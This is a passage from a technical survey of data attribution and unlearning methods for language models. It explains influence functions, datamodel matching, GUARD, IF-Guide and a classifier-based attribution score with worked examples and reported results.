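When the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the standard gradient is only a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. The tokens that state a well-learned fact therefore contribute almost nothing, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their contribution further with less relevant tokens. In a function task with 50 documents per fact and distractors, the plain dot product of gradients found 1% of the right documents. Using only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document raised this to 30%, switching to log-odds instead raised it to 35%, and making both changes raised it to 100%.

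A method can have low recall and still estimate influence correctly. When 50 documents teach the same fact, each can have a true leave-one-out influence near zero, because the other 49 still teach it. The benchmark measures whether a method finds the whole group, which is closer to what unlearning needs but differs from what the influence function estimates.

The retraining check that Yu and colleagues ran on another fact-tracing benchmark is therefore more informative. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model with eight random seeds, and measured how far its accuracy on the facts fell. When they removed the most documents, switching to log-odds increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK. With both changes, the drop rose from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the plain dot product. The changes evidently helped to find documents that mattered as a group. The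 test questions had one-token answers, so it is unclear how well this carries over to the full sentences in TOFU.

Results also depend on the task. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, tests methods on selecting training data, filtering toxic or biased data, and tracing facts. No method was best on all three, and simple baselines that don't use attribution were sometimes good enough. The results were also sensitive to the design of the evaluation. A good score for tracing facts is therefore weak evidence that a method will work for another purpose.

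### Measuring influence by unlearning

Isonuma and Titov reverse the usual relationship between attribution and unlearning. Their method, UnTrac, applies gradient ascent to one training dataset and measures how much the loss on a test set changes:

influence of Z on Z′ = loss on Z′ after unlearning Z − loss on Z′ before.

If unlearning a dataset makes the model much worse at predicting toxic text, for example, the dataset probably contributed to that ability. UnTrac takes many actual steps instead of extrapolating from one, as the influence function does. With a single step on all the data, UnTrac reduces to the dot product of gradients under ordinary gradient descent, and to the influence function under Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse Hessian.

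UnTrac needs a separate unlearning run for every training dataset. A variant, UnTrac-Inv, unlearns the test set instead and measures the change in loss on each training dataset, so one run covers them all. It approximates UnTrac only when unlearning takes a few steps with large batches.

To check both methods, Isonuma and Titov trained a language model with 125 million weights on eight datasets, then retrained it with one dataset left out each time. The table gives the correlation between estimated and actual influence when the datasets were equal in size.

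| Method | Toxic text | Gender-biased text | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of gradients | −0.12 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Influence function (Arnoldi approximation) | −0.07 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| TracIn | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| UnTrac | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| UnTrac-Inv | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

UnTrac and UnTrac-Inv were the most consistent methods, but UnTrac's correlation of 0.42 on toxic text is modest, and the researchers had chosen the settings on that test. Eight datasets are too few for a statistically significant correlation, so the researchers split each test set into parts and averaged the results. The results also depended heavily on the optimiser. UnTrac reached 0.42 with Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each weight's step, but its correlation on the same test was −0.15 with plain gradient descent.

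Isonuma and Titov's reference models also differ from the retrained model that unlearning is meant to match. When they left out a dataset, they kept the number of training steps the same so that they could compare kinds of data without favouring large datasets. The model therefore trained on more of the remaining data. This measures the effect of replacing a dataset, but a developer who honours a withdrawal needs to know the effect of removing it.

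Gradient ascent also has problems as a way to measure influence. On TOFU it severely damaged the model, and when every answer becomes gibberish, the size of the damage is little help in identifying which answers depended on the forget set. The experiments in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* showed that the effect of gradient ascent also depends on when the model saw the data. Part of that dependence may reflect a real difference in influence, but the experiments don't separate this from error in the method.

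In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) apply the inverse idea to single generated texts. Starting from the trained model, they take ten gradient steps that make the text more likely and, separately, ten that make it less likely. A training passage gets a high score if its loss differs strongly between the two resulting models. They tested this on small GPT-2-style models that they trained from scratch on Wikipedia abstracts or literature.

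Berdoz and colleagues mainly test their method by taking one training step on the highest-ranked passages and measuring the relative change in the generated text's probability. With 20 passages on the Wikipedia model, the change was 76.7% for their method, 68.3% for BM25 and 8.9% for random passages. On literature, it was 471% for their method and 43% for random passages. This test resembles the method, since both measure how a few gradient steps on one text affect another. They therefore also retrained from scratch without the top passages, and the loss on the generated text rose more than it did when they removed the passages chosen by competing methods. They ran this second test on only four texts, and the training passages overlapped by half, so much of a removed passage could remain in its neighbours.

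### What a query costs

Each MAGIC calculation estimates how any possible removal would affect one query. Retraining has to be repeated for each removal, but the retrained model can be tested on every query, so retraining may take less compute when there is only one forget set. A MAGIC pass takes about as much compute as training, and at 20 minutes per pass, attributing all 400 forget answers in TOFU separately would take more than five days. Estimates save compute when a developer wants to compare many possible removals, such as all the combinations of 20 data owners.

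*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by sharing passes between queries. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can measure a weighted combination of many queries' influence scores. The method uses fewer passes than queries and reconstructs each query's scores from the measured combinations, with an additional forward calculation for each pass. The expected datamodeling score is roughly the length of the part of a query's influence vector that the measurements capture, divided by the vector's full length. Capturing 81% of the squared length would give about 0.9 of the score that full MAGIC achieves.

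They propose two methods for choosing the combinations, MAGE and SPELL. MAGE is designed to reproduce the influence scores, so queries with large influences count more. SPELL gives every query equal weight, which suits the datamodeling score. On an image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights, each method outperformed the available alternatives on its own objective.

The main costs of the different approaches are as follows.

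| Method | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Retraining | One training run for each removal |
| MAGIC | One pass through the training run for each query |
| MAGE and SPELL | Fewer passes than queries, plus a forward calculation for each pass |
| TracIn | Gradients of the training examples at every saved version of the model |
| UnTrac | One unlearning run for each training dataset |
| UnTrac-Inv | One unlearning run for each test set, then the loss on the training data |
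| Method of Berdoz and colleagues | 20 gradient steps for each text, then the loss on the training data under two models |

Even the estimators that need less computation can use a lot in total. The main attribution experiments by Yu and colleagues took about 2,400 GPU-hours on high-end chips, although they covered many methods and datasets.

### Small models as stand-ins

A developer could also save money by measuring influence in a small model and assuming it carries over to a large one. Khaddaj and colleagues tested this assumption for changes in the whole training mix. They trained language models on ten collections of text and compared the losses of models with 57 million and 760 million weights. The small models used 175 times less compute.

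Across the ten collections, the small model's loss explained 99% of the variance in the large model's loss on general web text and on a test of common-sense sentence completion. It explained 97% on a set of trivia questions but only 65% on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. The smallest models, with 40 million weights and 370 times less compute, were noticeably worse predictors on the trivia questions and SQuAD. On some tests, a small model's loss tracked the large model's even though its accuracy was no better than chance.

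These results concern large changes to the training data, such as using Wikipedia instead of scientific papers. Khaddaj and colleagues tested the attribution of individual examples only in image classifiers. Making the estimates with a model 1,000 times smaller than the target lowered the datamodeling score only slightly, from 0.21 to 0.19, but the score was already low. For language models, the evidence is weakest for facts learned from a single document, where a data owner would need it most. A small model may never memorise an obscure fact that a large model learns from one document, in which case it can't be used to estimate how much the large model depends on that document.

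### The case against influence functions

Critics have argued that the approach is unsuited to large neural networks. Schioppa and colleagues showed in 2023, according to Isonuma and Titov, that influence functions can predict the effect of a limited number of further training steps but are unlikely to match leave-one-out retraining. Basu and colleagues had earlier objected that removing many examples moves the weights too far for a linear estimate to be accurate. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing a document, changing its weight slightly and replacing part of the training mix are different interventions, so an estimate for one doesn't justify conclusions about another.

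Matlin and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the documents that made a small language model toxic. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but clearly damaged the model's general ability to predict text. When Coalson and colleagues instead used the influence scores of individual tokens and penalised the worst clusters during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. Averaging the scores over whole documents had evidently obscured useful information, much as in the fact-tracing experiments by Yu and colleagues.

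MAGIC's accuracy suggests that earlier influence estimates failed on small random deletions mainly because they approximated the derivative crudely. But MAGIC differentiates through the actual training run, so its success doesn't show that methods that need less compute, such as EK-FAC or TRAK, are accurate. The convergence proof by Mlodozeniec and colleagues shows that influence functions can make sense for non-convex losses, but it establishes when two estimates agree with each other, not when either agrees with retraining after a large removal.

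For unlearning, the most relevant test would remove all of an owner's data from a fine-tuned language model and compare the predicted change in each answer with the actual change. Isonuma and Titov come close by leaving out whole datasets, including four small task datasets in a model with three billion weights. However, they compared standardised values and correlations, which can show which dataset is most influential but not how much of the model's behaviour would change without it.

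## How can a measure of influence be turned into a method of removal?

A developer who can estimate how the forget set changed a model can try to undo the change. Researchers have used influence estimates to correct the weights directly, to predict the outputs a retrained model would give, and to choose which training data to act on. Lu and colleagues instead train the model to lower an attribution score.

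### Correcting the weights with a Newton step

When 12 is removed from the numbers 2, 4 and 12, the influence function moves the mean from 6 to 4 instead of 3, because it uses the curvature of the loss with 12 still included. A Newton step uses the curvature of the retained loss. If L_R is the loss on the retain set and H_R is its Hessian, one step from the trained weights θ* gives

θ_new = θ* − H_R⁻¹ ∇L_R(θ*).

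For the retained numbers 2 and 4, the summed loss at θ = 6 has the gradient (6 − 2) + (6 − 4) = 6 and the second derivative 2. The step therefore ends at 6 − 6/2 = 3, which is exactly right. Newton's method fits a quadratic to the loss at the current weights and moves to its minimum, so it is exact when the loss is quadratic, as it is here. With other losses, the fit gets worse further from the current weights, so removing a lot of data is harder than removing a little.

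The step is closely related to gradient ascent. At the minimum of the full loss, the summed gradients of the forget set and the retain set cancel, so ∇L_R(θ*) = −∇L_F(θ*) and the step becomes

θ_new = θ* + H_R⁻¹ ∇L_F(θ*).

The influence-based update is gradient ascent on the forget set, except that the curvature of the loss on the retained data limits how far the weights move in each direction.

A Newton step usually leaves a small error, which could reveal something about the removed data. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) describes an algorithm by Sekhari and colleagues (2021) that adds random Gaussian noise to the weights after the step. If the noise is large compared with the error, the result is hard to distinguish from a retrained model with the same noise. This gives the kind of (ε, δ) guarantee described earlier, but it requires a bound on the error. Researchers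 have proved such bounds for convex losses, but for neural networks they generally have to change the training procedure or make strong assumptions.

A model with two weights shows what can go wrong in a large network. It predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. The retain example has inputs (1, 0) and target 1, and the forget example has inputs (1, 1) and target 3. Training from (0, 0) on both examples gives the weights (1, 2), while training on the retain example alone gives (1, 0). Unlearning should therefore change θ₂ from 2 to 0.

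A Newton step can't do this. At (1, 2) the model fits both examples perfectly, so both gradients are zero. The retained data also don't constrain θ₂, so the retained loss is flat along it and H_R has no inverse. Damping would make H_R invertible, but with a zero gradient the step would still be zero. The retrained model has θ₂ = 0 only because training started there.

Large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so they can have the same problem. *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (2024) nevertheless reports that adapted versions of the method can remove selected examples or whole classes, either at once or over a sequence of requests. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) applies EK-FAC, the compact approximation of the curvature, to language models. Its aim is somewhat different, because it treats the forget set as a sample of a broader kind of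 text to suppress, and a model retrained without the forget set might still produce some of that text.

### Predicting what the retrained model would output

Another option is to estimate the retrained model's outputs, then use further training to find weights that produce them. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called datamodel matching. The method is designed to solve the "missing targets" problem, which is that gradient ascent has no target for each forget example.

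Let β_i(x) be the datamodel weight of training example i for input x. Subtracting the weights of the forget set from the original output f_x(θ₀) gives a prediction of the retrained model's output:

h(x) = f_x(θ₀) − Σ β_i(x), summed over the forget set.

The algorithm first computes a target h(x) for all forget examples and a random sample of retain examples. It then fine-tunes the original model on them to reduce the squared difference between each output and its target, ‖f_x(θ) − h(x)‖². The difference is zero once an output reaches its target, so training doesn't push it further. In the experiments, examples that had reached their targets usually stayed there. With SCRUB, an earlier method that pushes outputs on forget examples away from their original values, many examples overshot and ended up worse.

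This approach solves the two-weight problem. The retrained model predicts 1 for both examples, so matching it requires θ₁ = 1 and θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, which gives (θ₁, θ₂) = (1, 0). Matching the retain example alone would leave θ₂ at 2.

Georgiev and colleagues observed the same effect in a linear regression with 400 weights and 100 training examples, five of which they wanted to forget. Less than 0.01% of the necessary change in the weights, measured by squared length, lay in directions that the retain examples could determine. Matching the retrained model's predictions on the retain set alone therefore made almost none of that change. Adding gradient ascent to ordinary training on the retain set brought the weights closer to the retrained model's at first, but they later diverged.

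They also proved that with small random batches, matching on both sets reduces the error exponentially in this kind of regression. With ordinary training on the retain set, the error falls no faster than 1/t² after t steps. The proof assumes that the retrained model's predictions are known exactly.

### How well datamodel matching works

The main experiments used two image classifiers, a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on Living-17, a subset of ImageNet. Of the 12 forget sets, some were random sets of 10 to 1,000 images, and others were coherent groups, such as dogs facing in a similar direction. Coherent groups are more like the data that an owner would withdraw.

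To evaluate the results, Georgiev and colleagues trained 100 models without the forget set and produced 100 unlearned models for comparison. For each image they recorded every model's margin, its score for the correct class relative to the other classes, and sorted the margins into bins. The KL divergence of margins, or KLoM, is

KLoM(x) = Σ_b p_b · log(p_b / q_b),

where p_b and q_b are the shares of retrained and unlearned models in bin b. A perfect match scores 0. Empty bins count as 0.00001 to avoid division by zero, which limits the score to about 12. The measure looks at whole distributions, as the definition of unlearning requires, and a model reduced to random guessing scores badly. It also gives a separate score for each image, so a good average can't hide failures on a few of them.

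Georgiev and colleagues first tested the fine-tuning on its own, using the real outputs of retrained models as targets. The fine-tuned models came close to the retrained ones with less than 5% of the compute of full retraining, while a new model trained from scratch needed more than 60% to do as well on the forget set. Fine-tuning with predicted targets worked nearly as well as with real ones.

On CIFAR-10, the unlearned models had a test accuracy of 89.5% to 89.9%, compared with 88.3% to 88.5% for the retrained models. Strictly speaking, even this improvement is a mismatch with the retrained models. Gradient ascent was far less reliable. With the settings that gave its best results on one forget set, accuracy fell to 10.9%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes.

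Matching was weaker on the retain set of Living-17, where the original models had overfitted. When Georgiev and colleagues trained new models on randomly cropped and flipped images, which reduces overfitting, the 95th percentile of KLoM on the retain set fell from 2.88 to 0.62. A language model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples could easily have the same problem.

The 5% figure excludes the compute needed to build the datamodels. For the main results, Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 models on random halves of the data, equivalent to about 10,000 full training runs. They found that 1,000 models, or about 500 full runs, were enough for effective unlearning. If each removal then saves 95% of a retraining run, it takes about 530 removals to save as much compute as those 1,000 models required.

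Using TRAK to estimate the weights reduced the computation needed for attribution by a factor of 1,000. The results were worse but still better than those of earlier methods. Georgiev and colleagues note that even the most efficient attribution methods require at least about as much computation as training the original model. For a single removal, retraining would take no more computation and be more accurate.

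The predictions can also be wrong because the datamodel is linear. In the example of two owners with the same fact, each copy has a weight of ½ when the datamodel is fitted on random halves of the data. If both owners withdraw, the prediction is 1 − ½ − ½ = 0, which is correct. If only A withdraws, the prediction is ½, but a retrained model would still score 1 because B's copy remains in the data, so fine-tuning towards ½ would remove too much. If A and B instead hold two pieces of information that are only useful together, the prediction after A withdraws is again ½, but the correct value is 0, so fine-tuning would remove too little.

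Including the effects that examples have on one another is still important. Georgiev and colleagues tried using only each example's effect on the model's output for that same example. This worked for random forget sets but not for coherent ones, where similar images reinforce each other.

A developer could also skip the fine-tuning and subtract the estimated influence from the outputs whenever someone uses the model. The corrected outputs came close to those of retrained models. But Georgiev and colleagues point out that every new input would need its own datamodel and that the original weights would remain, which may be unacceptable if the purpose is privacy.

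None of these experiments used a language model. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten output scores per image, whereas Llama2 has 32,000 for every token, and estimating a datamodel for each score would take a great deal of computation. The experiments also covered only one removal at a time. After many removals, the model may have changed so much that the datamodels no longer describe it.

### Choosing which examples to unlearn

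Less ambitious methods leave the unlearning algorithm as it is and use attribution to decide how strongly to apply it to each example. Niu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, start from the fact that unlearning some forget examples does more damage to the retain set than unlearning others. They score forget example i by

a_i = ḡ_Rᵀ g_i,

where g_i is its gradient and ḡ_R is the average gradient over the retain set. A small gradient-ascent step of size η on that example raises the average retain loss by about η·a_i. Examples with high scores then receive low weights:

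w_i = n_F · exp(−a_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(−a_j/τ).

Here n_F is the number of forget examples, and the average weight is always 1. The temperature τ controls how much the weights differ. With two forget examples that score 0 and 1 and τ = 1, the weights are about 1.46 and 0.54. The expected damage to the retain set from a small step is then 0.27η, compared with 0.5η under equal weights.

Niu and colleagues tested this on TOFU with a 10% forget set. Adding the weights to gradient ascent raised recall on the retain set from 0.0018 to 0.224, which is still very low. The retrained model reached 0.917 in experiments by Lu and colleagues, though they used different settings.

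The weights were more useful with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a bounded alternative to gradient ascent. Niu and colleagues measured the damage with a "sacrifice rate", where lower is better. The rate based on ROUGE-L fell from 31.69 for NPO alone to 14.32 with the weights. It was 17.78 when they calculated the scores from only 20% of the retain set, so a developer who no longer has all the data could still use the method. On MUSE, another unlearning benchmark, the weighted method kept more knowledge about retained news articles than a competing method (50.0 compared with 43.1), but its privacy score was 13.7 points worse than the best method's.

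GUARD avoids the Hessian. Niu and colleagues prove that their score is proportional to the Hessian-based influence on the retain set, apart from an error that depends on how much the curvature varies between directions. This error may be large in language models, given how much the two kinds of score disagreed in Schoenegger and Roth's study. But GUARD only needs to predict how a gradient-ascent step will affect the retain set, not the effect of retraining, and for a small step the dot product is the right quantity. However, the weights come from the original model and stay fixed for all five passes over the forget set, so they may become outdated as the model changes. They also don't determine when to stop, so GUARD doesn't solve the missing-targets problem.

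In *When unlearning is free*, Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) go further and leave some forget examples out entirely. They argue that if the model would have behaved the same without an example, there is nothing to unlearn. Their procedure estimates the influence of every training example, drops the least influential ones from both the forget set and the retain set, and runs an existing unlearning method on what remains.

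To see whether such examples exist, they retrained models without the lowest-ranked examples and then tested the models on those examples. The best estimates used self-influence, the effect of an example on the model's prediction for that same example. They could leave out about 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the training set, with almost no loss of accuracy on those images. The same was true of about 8,000 examples from the reading-comprehension set SQuAD. The low-influence images were mostly planes, cars, ships and trucks, which are probably easier to tell apart than cats, deer and horses.

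Kleiman and colleagues then combined their procedure with the top three methods from a 2023 unlearning competition, which reduced running time by up to 50% with little change in accuracy. They also ran a membership inference test, using a simple classifier to distinguish forget examples from test examples by the model's outputs. For the top-ranked method, the classifier's accuracy was close to guessing in both cases, at 50.9% after unlearning the full forget set and 50.7% after skipping examples in the bottom 60% by influence.

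Part of the justification is a theorem that, for a strictly convex and sufficiently smooth loss, the error in the estimated influence of a forget set grows with the square of the share of data removed. The influence itself grows roughly in proportion to that share, so the relative error is about as large as the share, as it was for the mean.

Judging examples one at a time can be unsafe despite the theorem. Suppose both owners of the shared fact withdraw their copies. Each copy has zero influence while the other is present, so the procedure could skip both, and the model would keep a fact it should have lost. The retraining experiments partly address this because they removed thousands of low-influence examples together. But they measured average accuracy, which would hardly change if the model lost a few facts that only the removed examples contained.

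The choice of influence score also matters. In the unlearning experiments, Kleiman and colleagues ranked examples by their effect on test images, although self-influence had worked better in their comparison. A text that contains someone's phone number may have no effect on typical test questions even if the model has memorised the text. Self-influence is more likely to detect this memorisation.

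### Suppressing influential tokens during training

Attribution can also change the training objective. *IF-Guide* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues) does this in the toxicity experiments mentioned earlier, where penalising individual tokens worked much better than removing whole documents.

They give each training token a score that compares its influence on toxic and harmless completions:

S = −(g_toxic − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ.

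Here g_toxic and g_safe are the average gradients of the log probabilities of toxic and harmless completions, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the token. Subtracting g_safe removes the influence of punctuation and common words, which affect both kinds of completion. The method selects tokens in the top 1% of scores and their immediate neighbours, starting with documents that contain many of these tokens, and stops when it has selected 2% of all tokens.

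Let p_j be the probability that the model assigns to training token j, and let T be the selected tokens. The new loss is

L = −Σ_{j not in T} log p_j + λ · Σ_{j in T} log p_j.

The first sum is ordinary training, and the second is gradient ascent on the selected tokens. Coalson and colleagues set λ to 1.

IF-Guide was tested on Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, trained on a billion tokens of web text. The share of test prompts with at least one toxic completion out of 25 fell from 56% to 5.4%. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose only slightly, from 25.8 to 26.8. When text flagged by a toxicity filter was removed instead, the share of prompts with a toxic completion was 30%. This comparison changes two things at once, because the filter selects different text and only removes it, while IF-Guide also penalises what it selects.

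Scoring a billion tokens with a one-billion-weight model would take 145 hours on a high-end processor. Using Pythia-160M and faster arithmetic reduced this to 7.5 hours.

For toxicity, it makes sense to make a model less toxic than it would have been without the toxic text. When a data owner withdraws their data, the same penalty could cause over-forgetting, because it lowers the probability of the selected tokens without limit. A developer training from scratch can leave the owner's data out instead. The penalty also works for fine-tuning an existing model, which is more relevant to unlearning, but it still has no target at which to stop.

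### Making the score itself the objective

Lu and colleagues propose a target that is the same for every forget example. Let DA(i, y) be a score between 0 and 1 that states how far an answer y is credited to owner i. They train the model to minimise

Σ_i average of DA(i, y),

where the sum runs over the owners who have withdrawn and the average runs over the model's answers to questions about each owner's data. The shared target is 0, the score that they expect an ideal attribution function to give after perfect removal.

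Whether this is right depends on how the score is defined. For an influence function, zero is the wrong target. With 2, 4 and 12 in the training data, the mean is 6 and the estimated influence of 12 is

(12 − 6)/3 = 2.

After perfect removal the mean is 3, two numbers remain, and the same formula gives

(12 − 3)/2 = 4.5.

The influence of example 12 has more than doubled, even though the example has been removed. An influence function describes how a model would respond to a small change in an example's weight, whether or not the example was in the training data. Removing an example can increase its influence because a model often has more to learn from an example it has never seen.

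Training the model to bring this influence, (12 − θ)/3, to zero would move θ from 6 to 12, away from the correct value of 3. In general, an influence function contains the gradient of the loss on the removed example, which is zero when the model fits the example perfectly. A language model could therefore bring the influence of a forget text to zero by memorising it completely.

Using the exact leave-one-out influence wouldn't help either. Removing 12 lowers the mean by 3. This influence measures the data's effect on training, so it stays the same however the current model changes. Unlearning should instead bring the difference between the current model and the retrained one to zero, which is θ − 3 in this example. Datamodel matching minimises an estimate of this difference.

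Zero can be the right target for a score that measures traces of an owner's data in an answer. In text watermarking, for example, each owner's texts carry a hidden mark before training, and the score measures whether that mark appears in the answer. A model trained without those texts would not have learned the mark, so its score should be close to zero. However, an unlearned model could also get a low score if it stopped producing the mark but retained the content.

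The score also has to measure the influence of the withdrawn owners as a group. If it measured each owner's leave-one-out influence separately, the objective would already be at its minimum for a fact that appears in both A's and B's data, even though the model could still reproduce that fact.

Lu and colleagues rejected leave-one-out, Shapley values and influence functions because they require too much computation. The example of the mean suggests that influence functions would be unsuitable for this objective even if they were easy to compute.

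### What each approach needs

The table compares what a developer must have in order to use each method.

| Method | Extra training runs | Information for attribution | Retained data | Target for forget examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton step | None | Gradients and curvature | Needed for the curvature | Estimated retrained weights |
| Datamodel matching | 1,000 to 20,000 on half the data, or 300 saved checkpoints with TRAK | Outputs of the retrained models, or gradients with TRAK | At least about 4% for fine-tuning | Predicted retrained outputs |
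| GUARD | None | Gradients | A 20% sample can be enough | None |
| Skipping low-influence examples | None | Gradients, and curvature for some estimates | Depends on the unlearning method | None |
| IF-Guide | One training or fine-tuning run | Gradients and curvature | Needed for training | None |
| Minimising a score | None, if the score doesn't need them | A score for every new answer | Needed to protect other abilities | Zero, if the score is suitable |

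Only the Newton step and datamodel matching try to estimate the retrained model. Both are difficult to apply to a language model fine-tuned once on several owners' data, as in the experiments by Lu and colleagues. The Newton step needs a usable curvature matrix for billions of weights, and datamodel matching needs more training runs than it would save.

Minimising a score avoids both requirements, but the score must take very little compute, because the model generates new answers throughout training and each one needs a score. Even one round of attribution with MAGIC would take days, and the results would be out of date as soon as the model changed.

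## Why use a text classifier instead, and what does its score measure?

In their main TOFU experiment with DareU, Lu and colleagues score each answer 15 times as the model writes it, so one pass over the 400 forget questions requires about 6,000 scores. The whole unlearning run took about eight minutes, which leaves less than a tenth of a second for each score.

MAGIC would need about 83 days to compute 6,000 scores. Influence functions are faster but still too slow. Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to calculate influence scores for 1,000 training examples on a model about the size of Llama2-7B, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian. A developer could add up the forget set's gradients once and reuse the sum, so each score would take only one new gradient. At the same speed, 6,000 scores would still take almost two hours, compared with 20 minutes to retrain Llama2-7B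 on TOFU. This estimate is rough because the hardware and data differ, and it ignores that the stored gradients go out of date as the model changes.

A small text classifier has no such problem. It needs one training run, and after that each score takes a single forward pass.

### How the classifier works

Before unlearning starts, Lu and colleagues train a second, smaller language model to recognise whose data a text resembles. They use TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights, when the main model is Llama2-7B, and a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights when it is Qwen3-8B. An extra output layer, called a classification head, turns the small model's internal summary of a text into one probability for each data owner.

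Most of the small model's weights stay fixed. Lu and colleagues train only the head and a set of LoRA adapters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA.

The rank r limits how complicated the change can be, and α sets its size. The training examples are the owners' reference answers, without the questions. For each answer y* from owner i, training reduces the loss −log p(i | y*), which is small when the classifier gives the right owner a high probability. This takes five passes through TOFU or 15 through the arXiv abstracts. The attribution score of a new answer y is then simply

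DA(i, y) = p(i | y).

### The score under Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows what a perfectly trained classifier would output:

p(i | y) = w_i · p(y | i) / Σ_j w_j · p(y | j).

Here p(y | i) is the probability of drawing the text y from owner i's data, w_i is the share of the classifier's training examples that come from owner i, and the sum runs over all owners. A real classifier only approximates this, by generalising from its training texts to similar ones.

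The formula uses no information about the model that wrote the text, so the score measures only how much more typical the text is of one owner's data than of the other owners' data. This is not quite corroboration as Worledge and colleagues define it, because a false statement could score highly if it used an owner's names and phrasing.

The weights w_i can also separate the score from influence. Lu and colleagues draw a batch from each owner in turn, so if the batches are the same size, every owner has the same weight regardless of how much data they supplied. Suppose owner A has 20 texts, owner B has 200, and each has one copy of the same sentence. The sentence makes up 5% of A's texts and 0.5% of B's, so A's score is

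0.05 / (0.05 + 0.005) ≈ 0.91,

and B's is 0.09. But the language model trained on one copy from each, and removing either copy should have about the same effect. The difference in scores disappears when owners supply equal amounts of data.

### Text that belongs to nobody

The classifier's scores always sum to one over the owners on the list, even if the text is unrelated to all of them. Suppose a text has a probability of 0.02 under A's data and 0.01 under both B's and C's. The scores are ½, ¼ and ¼. If the text were a million times rarer in all three collections, the scores would be the same. If it could not have come from any of them, every term in the formula would be nearly zero, and the scores would depend on how the network extrapolates.

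The classifier's scores for gibberish, for example, don't indicate where the text came from. For the question about Edward Patrick Sullivan's book, the classifier gave the string of repeated "keen" a score of 0.28 for the forget data, although nobody's data contains such a text. The model's outputs after gradient ascent, all gibberish, had an average score of only 0.013.

The classifier gave the original model's answer a score of 0.9998 and the retrained model's answer, with its made-up title "The X-Ray of Shadows", a score of 0.006. This is the result Lu and colleagues want, and it suggests that the classifier uses more than the surname, since the retrained answer also mentions Sullivan. But the classifier also assigns the remaining probability of 0.994 to the other owners, even though the model invented the book.

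The score also depends on the number of owners. For any text, the average score over owners is 0.05 with 20 owners and 0.5 with two. A low score for one owner therefore requires higher scores for others. Lu and colleagues present this as an advantage because it steers the model towards answers that resemble the remaining owners' data. However, a retrained model can also answer from its pretraining or make something up, and such answers belong to no owner. If several owners withdraw, their scores should be added, because an answer can become less like one withdrawing owner's data by becoming more like another's.

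A developer could add a class for "none of these owners". The classifier would then need examples of outside text, and its scores would depend on which examples the developer chose.

### Resemblance and influence

An answer can resemble the forget set, be influenced by it, both or neither.

| | The forget set influenced the answer | The forget set did not influence the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer resembles the forget set | The original model names "Nell: A Tale of Emerald Isle" as Sullivan's book | A model recites a well-known abstract that it had already memorised in pretraining |
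| The answer does not resemble the forget set | A model fine-tuned on lists of numbers starts to name the wolf as its favourite animal | A model names the capital of France |

The classifier works as intended for the Sullivan book and the capital of France. The memorised abstract gets a high score even though retraining would leave the answer unchanged, so training the model to lower the score would cause over-forgetting. The wolf example comes from a real experiment described below. Nothing in the answer links it to the numbers, but they still influenced it, so a low score would be misleading.

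The score is wrong more often on some datasets than on others. TOFU suits a classifier because text that closely matches an invented author's details probably comes from the fine-tuning data. The arXiv abstracts are less suitable because a match may come from pretraining, and papers in different categories can cover similar topics.

### How accurate is the classifier?

Lu and colleagues tested the classifier on answers that the original model gave to TOFU questions. It picked the correct owner 87.7% of the time. A classifier based on DeBERTaV3, a model that encodes sentences as numbers, reached 87.8%, though its accuracy varied more between runs. WASA, a watermarking method, reached 79.4%.

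Nobody knew which training data had caused each answer, so Lu and colleagues assumed that the source was the question's owner and counted that label as correct. Their argument, that the original model closely reproduces the reference answers, is reasonable for invented authors. But the test measures how often the classifier recognises the question's owner from the answer. If A and B supplied the same fact and the model learned it from B, the correct label for an answer to A's question would still be A.

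The test was also fairly easy, because the classifier mostly had to recognise slightly altered versions of the reference answers it had trained on. The accuracy figures don't cover the answers produced during unlearning, which become less familiar to the classifier. Even for the original model's forget answers, the average score was 0.738, so the classifier assigned about a quarter of the probability to other owners on average.

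### Does a watermark do better?

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced WASA in *Source Attribution for Large Language Model-Generated Data*. Before training, the developer assigns each data provider a code of ten characters, chosen from six Unicode characters that are invisible on most screens, which allows about 60 million codes. The developer inserts the code into the 20% of the provider's sentences with the most distinctive words. The model learns to produce the codes along with the text, and a decoder matches each code to a provider.

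A model can learn a watermark's code only from marked data, so a watermark seems closer to influence than a classifier's score. However, the model also learns which kind of text goes with which code. When Wang and colleagues deleted the codes from generated sentences and had the model write new ones for the cleaned text, 71.6% of the new codes were correct, compared with 74.8% of the originals. The model was evidently acting much like a text classifier. Wang and colleagues also define the source of a text as the provider whose data it "correlates the most with", and they leave pretraining data out of their main experiments.

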